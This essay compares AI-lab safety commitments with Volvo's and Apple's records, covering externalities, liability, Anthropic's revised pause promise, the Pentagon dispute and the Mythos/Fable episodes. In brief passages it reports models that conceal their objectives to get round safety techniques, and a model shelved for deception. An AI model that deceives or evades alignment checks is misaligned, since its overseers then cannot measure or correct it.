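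An AI model's abilities are like a car's weight in this respect. If a model can find software flaws, a company can use it to repair its own systems, and a criminal can use it to break into someone else's. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing, which Nolan quotes, that attackers have already used AI to discover such flaws. A firm without a good model therefore has a reason to buy one, just as the driver of a small car has a reason to buy a heavier car. Reliability can also do harm, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful to a fraudster.

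Anthropic spends money on protecting strangers from its customers. In September it disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Most of that work does very little to protect the customers themselves, so their self-interest is unlikely to be the main reason for it. The main reason might be fear of scandal or regulation, or concern for the victims.

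### Volvo's protection for people outside the car

Volvo has also added safety features that protect people who don't buy its cars. In 2010 it introduced a system that detects pedestrians and brakes automatically, which can prevent a collision at up to 35 kilometres an hour. Two years later its V40 became the first car with an airbag for pedestrians, which Volvo describes in *Volvo Car Corporation's pedestrian airbag*. Seven sensors in the front of the car detect contact with something like a human leg. The car then releases the back of the bonnet, and the airbag lifts it ten centimetres and covers the hard parts around the windscreen, where pedestrians suffer the worst head injuries. The buyer benefits only by being less likely to kill someone, though many drivers would value that a good deal.

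Even so, the airbag helped Volvo sell the car. Since 2009 Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, has combined its scores for adult occupants, children, pedestrians and driver assistance into one overall rating. Volvo announced in *Record-breaking safety rating for the all-new Volvo V40 in Euro NCAP test* that the V40 had earned the best overall result to date. A buyer who looked only at the overall rating was also rewarding Volvo for protecting pedestrians, perhaps without knowing it.

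An overall grade for AI labs could have the same effect. A bank that chose its model by the lab's rank in the AI Safety Index would be paying for protection against biological weapons, even if it cared little about them. Car buyers have used star ratings for decades, but there is no public evidence that banks choose models this way.

Volvo's speed cap of 112 miles (180 kilometres) an hour did less for strangers. When the cap took effect, Volvo Cars said it would act to save lives "even if this means losing potential customers". Some customers threatened to cancel their orders, and a German tuning company set about removing the limit, according to Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter*. But as the Australian site carsales pointed out, hardly anywhere outside Germany allows driving that fast. When it announced the cap, Volvo Cars cited figures blaming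 speeding for a quarter of American road deaths in 2017, but very few of those deaths can have involved speeds above the cap.

*All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h* (Mahoney, 2020) reports that Volvo was thought to have considered a much lower speed cap. Such a cap would have protected far more people and lost far more sales. Volvo's main safety goal at the time, that nobody would be killed or seriously injured "in a new Volvo" by 2020, was also about its own customers.

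An agreement among carmakers probably did more for people outside the vehicle than either of these features. The stiff front structures of SUVs and pickups used to sit higher than those of cars, so in a crash they rode over the part of the car meant to absorb the force. Manufacturers began lining up the structures in 2009 under a voluntary commitment that IIHS helped to broker. In 2011–16, when some of the older designs were still in the sample, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. In 2017–22, they were 20% more likely to die. IIHS mainly credits the redesign, along with stronger cars and more side airbags.

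SUV buyers had no selfish reason to pay for this, so *s* × *H* cannot explain it. The whole industry moved together, which presumably helped because no company's vehicles became more expensive than its rivals'. The insurers that fund IIHS also cover people in both vehicles, so moving an injury from one to the other saves them nothing. AI labs have made joint commitments too, including the promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. But governments arranged that one, and no group of insurers with so much to lose has yet pushed the labs to go further.

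### A careful lab and the speed of the race

A lab that releases a better model may cause its rivals to speed up, whereas Volvo's sales don't make Toyota's cars faster. The release shows rivals what is possible, draws investors into the field, and takes customers whom rivals will try to win back. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though it had been developing similar technology for years and had been wary of releasing it.

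A lab can cause this external harm even if its own models are perfectly safe, which is also a problem for Anthropic's bet on keeping careful labs at the frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 30% chance of being first to build an extremely powerful system, and that its being first would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Its presence then lowers the risk by 3 points. But suppose its presence also makes everyone move faster, and each year of preparation lost adds 2 points. The bet is still worth making if Anthropic brings the system forward by one year, but not if it brings it forward by two, because that adds 4 points of risk, more than the 3 it removes.

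Nobody knows how much Anthropic speeds up AI development. The effect may be small, since OpenAI, Google and others would be competing fiercely without it and might have hired many of the same engineers. Anthropic has also published safety research that its rivals can use. But its effect on the pace has probably grown with its success. It has often had the best model in 2026, which puts more pressure on rivals than following a year behind the leader would.

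*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic ties its success to having the best frontier models and admits that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. But a month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model while asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026).

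Customers have no reason to correct this, because each round of the race gives them a better model, often at a lower price, while the added risk falls on everyone.

### Accidents that damage every lab

When Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because they might accelerate unexpectedly, worried drivers could buy from its competitors. An AI lab may not gain from a rival's disaster in this way. Anthropic warns investors, in a passage that Ortutay quotes, that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, even if its own models were not responsible.

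If this is right, a lab cannot protect itself much by being careful. Suppose four labs each have a 1% chance a year of an accident that turns the public against AI. The chance that at least one of them has such an accident in a given year is 3.9%. If one lab makes its own models perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 3.0%, so about three quarters of the danger to its business remains.

The lab then has a selfish reason to make its rivals safer too. American nuclear power companies recognized this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and within a year they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI labs have done something similar on a small scale, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models in 2025. But nuclear companies were mostly local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could open their plants to one another without losing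 business. AI labs do compete for customers, and they keep secret many of the details an inspector would need.

### Reliability research

One reply to the objection is that customers may pay for protection against catastrophe without meaning to. They want a model that follows instructions, reports its actions truthfully and resists manipulation, and such a model also seems less likely to cause a disaster. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this reply, because the deception that made the model a bad product might also have made it dangerous.

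Protecting the buyer and protecting everyone else overlap only partly. Customers will pay to remove the failures they encounter, but a catastrophe may come from behaviour that appears once in a billion conversations, or only when a model has an unusual opportunity. Commercial progress has not made such behaviour easier to find. Nolan reports that Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

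People also take more risks with things that seem safe. Anderson and Auffhammer cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers respond to better protection by driving less carefully. If a model makes half as many errors per task and a company therefore gives it four times as many tasks without checking the results, twice as many errors get through. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models already do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, so a hidden fault in one model could affect the training of the next.

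Reliability research probably reduces some catastrophic risks, especially those from models that are error-prone or easily fooled. It does much less to prevent a skilled terrorist from using a capable model to cause harm.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a seller pay for harm to strangers. If the lab in the earlier example had to compensate every victim, its precaution would save it $1 billion a year in expected damages, so it would spend the $200 million almost regardless of what customers were willing to pay.

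People who are not an AI lab's customers can sometimes get compensation from it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and authors and publishers could claim without being its customers. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover the full cost. But these victims knew who had copied their books, and Anthropic could afford to pay.

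Anderson and Auffhammer explain why liability has not solved the problem of heavy cars. Drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and a careful driver of a heavy pickup can still kill the people in a smaller car. Most drivers also could not pay for a death if found liable. The US government valued a life at $5.8 million in 2008 dollars, while only 7% of American families had a net worth above $1 million in 2001. Compulsory insurance barely helped, since 44 states required $25,000 or less of cover per injured person and two required none.

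AI labs have more money than drivers to pay for the harm they cause, though that harm could also be larger. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. A company worth that much could in principle pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Even without lawsuits, it would have a strong reason to avoid one, because customers and governments might abandon it. The earlier example therefore understates the private benefit of the precaution for such a lab. If a disaster would wipe out the full $2 trillion, cutting its chance by one in a thousand is worth $2 billion to shareholders.

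A start-up worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, so the same precaution would save its shareholders just $5 million. The largest lab also can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster did $20 trillion of damage, Anthropic's shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it. They would bear nothing if nobody could show which model had helped the terrorist, or if the disaster left no working courts.

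Insurance could fill part of the gap. A lab that had to insure against harm to others would pay a premium every year, even before any disaster, and an insurer could charge less for better safeguards. But Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The warning is plausible because insurers have recently paid out somewhat more than $100 billion a year worldwide for natural disasters, and a trillion-dollar claim would be many times that. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the filing mentions insurers' expertise as well as their capacity.

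Insurers would not cover a full-scale nuclear reactor disaster, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Reactor owners must now buy a large private policy and, after a major accident at any reactor, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the owners' liability. A similar scheme for AI would give labs a financial interest in one another's safety, but the public would still bear the largest losses, as it does with nuclear power.

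Liability can also discourage openness. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic worries its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". A lab that expects lawsuits has a reason to write less down, which leaves outsiders with less to check.

He objects mainly that the filing counts harms to other people only as possible costs to shareholders. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else, which he thinks would suit its status as a public benefit corporation. But that status gives outsiders little power over the company, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how the directors weigh outsiders' interests.

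### Rules for every lab

A person who won't pay extra for a safer model may still, without contradiction, vote for a law that makes every lab take the same precaution, because one customer's extra payment has almost no effect on the risk, while a law changes what all the labs do. Anthropic warns in its filing that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. That risk would be smaller if its domestic rivals had to do the testing too.

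Governments have a mixed record of protecting people outside the car. The European Union has required new car designs to offer some protection to pedestrians since 2005, while the United States did not propose a comparable rule until 2024. Economists have measured the danger of heavy vehicles for more than twenty years, but Congress has not adopted anything like the tax that Anderson and Auffhammer calculated. Nobody knows in advance whose lives such a tax would save, whereas owners of large pickups know what it would cost them.

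Catastrophic AI risk might be easier to legislate against, because almost everyone is a potential victim, including the customers, the legislators and the labs' own staff. Deciding what the law should require is harder. An inspector can measure the height of a bumper, and a law could already set a minimum standard for screening against biological weapons, but there is still no test for whether a model would turn against its developers.

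## What firms do when keeping the promise becomes expensive

No law yet makes every lab take the same precautions, so the safety of strangers depends largely on promises that each lab can revise. A firm can easily keep such a promise while it brings in more than it costs, so outsiders learn more about the leaders' own concern, *v*, from what the firm does once the promise becomes expensive. Apple has had to decide whether to keep its promise in that situation at least four times since 2016, and Anthropic had to do so repeatedly in 2026.

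### The FBI and a locked iPhone

In December 2015, a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one shooter's work iPhone, but agents did not know the passcode and feared the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection so the FBI could try every possible passcode.

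Apple had been telling customers since 2014 that it could not unlock their phones. In February 2016, a court ordered it to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Tim Cook refused in an open letter, arguing that software made for one phone could open others. Apple told the court that writing the software would take only six to ten people two to four weeks. Refusing was unpopular, with 51% of Americans in a Pew Research Center poll that month saying Apple should unlock the phone and 38% saying it should not. The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside firm opened the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel Apple to help.

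The refusal shows that Apple would put up with angry politicians, but not that it would give up much money. Nobody was threatening to stop it from selling phones in the United States. Complying might well have cost it more than refusing, because police forces everywhere would have asked for the same help, and privacy was already part of what Apple sold.

Apple was also less strict about iCloud, its online storage service, and gave the FBI the phone's backups stored there. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple, after the FBI objected, had dropped a plan to encrypt such backups so that even Apple could not read them. Reuters could not establish that the objection was the reason. Apple introduced this encryption as an option in December 2022.

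### Chinese and British users' data

A Chinese law that took effect in 2017 required companies to keep Chinese customers' data in China. In February 2018 Apple handed the storage of its Chinese users' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple also moved the encryption keys for those accounts from the United States to China. While the keys were in the United States, Chinese officials who wanted someone's data had to go through the American legal system.

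Apple said it had argued against applying the law to iCloud and lost, that it still controlled the keys, and that closing iCloud in China would have left customers with less privacy. The last point is plausible, because many customers would have moved to a Chinese service. But refusing to comply could also have been ruinous. Greater China brought in about $45 billion in fiscal 2017, nearly a fifth of Apple's revenue, and most iPhones came from Chinese factories. Apple's leaders would have had to value their Chinese customers' privacy very highly to take that risk.

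Apple gave up less in Britain. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered it to provide access to data protected by its strongest iCloud encryption, reportedly including the data of users in other countries. Only the user holds the keys to backups and photographs encrypted this way, so Apple could not comply without weakening the system. Instead, it withdrew the option from British customers in February. Apple can now read their backups and must hand them over when it receives a valid warrant, but customers elsewhere kept the protection.

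American officials objected to the order, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. Apple had not restored the option in Britain by the end of that year.

Apple could say that it had kept its promise never to build a back door, but it did so by withdrawing the encryption option, which did not help British customers who wanted it. Apple probably lost few sales, because the option was off by default and few people would give up an iPhone over it.

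### A plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check each photograph against known images of child sexual abuse before uploading it to iCloud. The phone would compute a kind of fingerprint for the photograph and compare it with fingerprints supplied by child protection groups. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would look at the images and report the user. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year.

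Privacy campaigners worried less about errors than about what governments might add to the list. A system that can look for abuse images can also look for political cartoons, and Apple's record in China suggested that it might not always be able to refuse such demands. Researchers soon made harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of other pictures. More than 90 campaign groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Apple postponed the scanning in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it introduced the stronger encryption that it later withdrew in Britain.

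Apple's decision protected its customers' privacy but harmed children, because people were sharing pictures of their abuse. In 2023 Apple reported 267 suspected cases to the American clearing house for such images, while Google reported almost 1.5 million. Victims sued Apple in 2024, seeking more than $1.2 billion. The campaigners' argument was strong and may have persuaded Apple, but customers were also demanding the same thing, so Apple could have made the same choice even if *v* were 0.

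Apple kept its privacy promise where paying customers cared about it, and compromised where a government could close a large market. Britain fits the second case only loosely. It is a much smaller market than China, and Apple gave way in Britain mostly because the law left it no way to keep offering the same encryption. In the United States, Apple could fight an order in open court with many of its customers on its side.

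### Volvo's laser sensor

Volvo's clearest recent reversal concerned the lidar sensor on the roof of its EX90 electric SUV, and no government was involved. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it can detect a pedestrian in the dark at long range. When Volvo unveiled the car in November 2022, it promoted the sensor heavily and made it standard, saying lidar could reduce accidents with severe outcomes by up to 20%.

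Volvo delivered the first cars in 2024 with a lidar sensor that collected data but did not yet help drivers avoid a crash. It then dropped lidar from the 2026 models. In November 2025 it ended its contract with its lidar supplier, Luminar, accusing the company of failing to meet its obligations. Luminar, which had made its own claim against Volvo, filed for bankruptcy the next month.

Volvo had a reasonable excuse, because a carmaker cannot rely on a supplier that is about to fail. But other companies make lidar, and Volvo chose not to wait for one of them. By the earlier estimates, a car 20% safer than average is worth about $60 a year to its buyer, or $600 over ten years. Luminar had hoped to charge $500 to $1,000 for a sensor. So even if Volvo believed its own 20% figure, the extra amount buyers would pay might barely have covered the sensor's cost, and most buyers placed no extra value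 on the protection it would have given pedestrians.

When Volvo dropped lidar, it removed a protection it had advertised but owners had never received, since the sensor had never been used to intervene on the road. There is little sign that customers minded.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, calls this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to be dangerous too.

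The promise was never absolute. Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, and it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that the second version widened this exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This was also in a footnote, which many readers missed.

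Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. One is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

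Neither situation looks likely to arise soon. OpenAI and Google release models every few months, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no one is close behind. The second condition fails if even one competitor is careless. The promise therefore stops applying in a close race with a reckless rival, which is when many people would most want someone to slow down.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly for biological weapons. Governments had become more interested in competing on AI than in making it safe. And some of the safeguards Anthropic had expected to need were more than any single company could put in place. For example, the research organization RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments was not yet possible. Anthropic could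 have defined the future safeguards so loosely that it was certain to comply, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but said the company had always been able to revise the policy. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If the evidence is ambiguous and one reading would stop the company's most important project, its staff will be tempted to choose the other.

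Critics saw a broken promise, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. Many, he writes, expect Anthropic to make an effort only where it doesn't interfere much with business. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on its models' risks. They also thought Anthropic had never been likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as the reason.

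The argument about competitors has the same structure as the earlier example in which neither lab would delay alone. It is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it wrote that their conduct was no excuse. The difference was the expected cost. Anthropic says that it put its first set of stronger safeguards in place in May 2025 at "reasonable costs", but that this might not be true of the next set. So it kept the promise while the costs were reasonable, and revised it before the largest expected costs arrived. It did so openly, which is better than quietly interpreting the old text to suit itself. Anthropic's list of the policy's versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

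### What a delay costs

A delay hurts an AI lab more than a carmaker because AI models go out of date much faster. Suppose a product sells for a period *L*, after which competitors' newer products replace it. If the maker launches it late by a period *d* and the competitors don't wait, it loses roughly

*d* / *L*

of the product's sales. The current Volvo XC90 went on sale in 2015 and was still selling ten years later. In 2023 Volvo postponed production of the EX90 by about half a year to finish its software. If the EX90 also sells for ten years, that delay costs Volvo about 5% of the model's sales. If an AI model sells well for six months, a delay of only six weeks costs 23%.

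In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic says that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It also warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

The 80% figure somewhat exaggerates the danger. If a lab had no competitors and moved all its customers to a new model every four months, all its revenue would come from new models, but a delay would cost it little because customers would keep paying for the old one. Anthropic moves many of its customers to new models, so some of them would presumably have waited for a delayed one. But it has competitors, and its growth slowed when customers found those competitors' models better.

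Anthropic's spending plans also make a long pause harder. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Anthropic will pay over many years and can use the computers to serve existing models during a pause, but with commitments that large, it still needs its sales to keep growing quickly. That need is hard to reconcile with its 2023 promise to arrange its finances around a possible pause, and may be another reason it no longer makes that promise.

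### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic put off training its next model anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and its protection of the model's weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety projects. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this.

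No customer had asked for the delay and no law required it. It could be expensive, based on the arithmetic above, and losing 100 skilled people from the teams that make Claude better hurts Anthropic even if the schedule slips no further. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and this delay is one of the better examples.

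Anthropic gave up less by slowing down than it appears. It could use the idle computers to serve paying customers. The announcement also accompanied Amodei's proposals for a law that would slow down every lab, and legislators are more likely to listen to a company that has already slowed down itself.

The decision may not have been new either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported on October 26 that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, and EconoTimes says the delay was meant to protect the weights from theft. If this was the same delay, Anthropic had chosen it at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public, and the investors who bought shares in November knew about it.

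### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's terms for the American military prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that AI models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy.

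The contract was worth at most $200 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. The threat that came with the demand put much more money at risk. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could force military contractors to stop using Claude as well. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars of revenue that year, though he had a reason to choose a high figure because Anthropic was seeking the court's protection. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that it contained similar limits.

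The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked it, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in Dubach). Her court largely sided with Anthropic again in August. But in September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case. According to Nolan, the company warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may demand extra protection in their contracts.

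The government's supporters argue that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. The appeals court's majority accepted a related argument, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery that Anthropic later strengthened this argument by secretly weakening Fable's answers on AI development, which showed it was able and willing to alter a model silently for the sake of a policy. Anthropic ended the secrecy within days, but he still has a point, because a general who relies on Claude would want to know that Anthropic could not secretly alter it.

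Refusing the Pentagon did bring Anthropic some benefits. That weekend Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. But app rankings measure recent downloads, not how many people keep using an app, and in June an analyst still considered Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product. The effect on staff may have been more valuable. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. If Anthropic had given in, it could have lost some of the people it most needed.

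Still, Anthropic refused knowing about the threat but not how customers or judges would react. Outsiders can probably learn more about its leaders' priorities from this decision than from any other it made in 2026. However, the decision is evidence about a narrow promise. Anthropic was willing to supply the military for almost every other purpose, and surveillance and autonomous weapons are different from the catastrophes that its scaling policy addresses.

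### Mythos, Fable and a government order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public and gave access to several dozen organizations, including Apple, so that they could repair their systems first. In June it released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards.

Cynics took the announcement for advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound very impressive. But after using Fable, Thompson found it believable that the model was a real advance and that the caution was justified. The two months of restraint protected people who were not Anthropic's customers, but cost the company sales. Those losses were limited because the whole industry was short of computing power that spring, and Anthropic could not have served everyone anyway.

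Soon after Fable's release, a government order led Anthropic to disable both models. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed it concerned a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said that a demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Thompson writes that the report seems to have come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models. White House officials suggested that Anthropic's leaders had been too casual about a real danger. By September, Anthropic had released updated versions of both models.

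Thompson asks why Anthropic would fight a government for doing exactly what the company claims to want. One fair answer is that a company can want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model and still object to an order that comes without reasons or a published standard. But with its best product off the market, Anthropic was hardly a neutral judge of whether the flaw was minor. It complied the same day and sent senior staff to Washington to argue its case. It had been able to refuse the Pentagon, which had asked for its cooperation, but this order made it illegal to go on selling.

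### Thirty days of customers' data

When Anthropic released Fable, it began keeping every customer's data for 30 days. This precaution conflicted with the privacy Anthropic had promised some businesses, and it mainly protects people other than those businesses.

Thompson suspected that Anthropic really wanted the data for training, but the rule is older than he implies. In 2023 Anthropic had already written that it should keep what people asked its more dangerous models, and what the models answered, for at least 30 days, so it did not invent the safety explanation for Fable. But the 2023 text allowed the customer to hold the records, for example in its own cloud account, which would have met most of Thompson's objection. And after Anthropic began applying the stronger safeguards in May 2025, it continued for another year to promise some businesses that it would keep nothing.

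Thompson predicted that if customers stayed, Anthropic would sooner or later train on their data. Instead, enough customers objected that in September Anthropic introduced the monitoring that Axios described, which does not require it to store business customers' data. Outsiders can't tell whether the new monitoring catches misuse as well as the original rule did. If it does, the original rule was needlessly intrusive. If it catches less, strangers lost some protection because customers didn't want to give up privacy for it.

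### What the older cases would have predicted

Someone who knew only Apple's and Volvo's records could have predicted the change to the data rule. Apple dropped its plan to scan photographs when customers objected, although the scanning would have protected children who were not its customers. Anthropic also gave way to its paying customers. They would also have expected Anthropic to obey the order to suspend Fable, as Apple had obeyed the Chinese law.

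Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment resembles Volvo's removal of lidar. Each firm had promised a future protection, found it harder to deliver than expected, and gave it up without losing many customers. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which explained its decision at length. It is also a little generous, since a pause was meant to prevent far worse things than car crashes.

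Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon is harder to compare with Apple's record. Apple won admirers by publicly defying its own government in its fight with the FBI, but the FBI never threatened its sales. When China did, Apple gave way. Anthropic refused under a threat and then suffered the consequences. It had less at stake than Apple had in China, where a fifth of Apple's revenue and most of its factories were at risk, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have refused with that much to lose.

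Neither company's dealings with governments or customers gave reason to expect Anthropic's delays of Mythos in April and of its next model's training in November. The nearest precedent is Volvo's small-overlap crash testing, which it did for two decades without credit from any rating agency. Those tests protected Volvo's own buyers, whereas Anthropic's delays mostly protected people other than its customers. The delays are the strongest evidence that Anthropic will bear some cost to reduce catastrophic risks.

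They were also short. Under the 2023 policy, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the present delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is satisfied, and each extra week will cost it more if its rivals have kept going.
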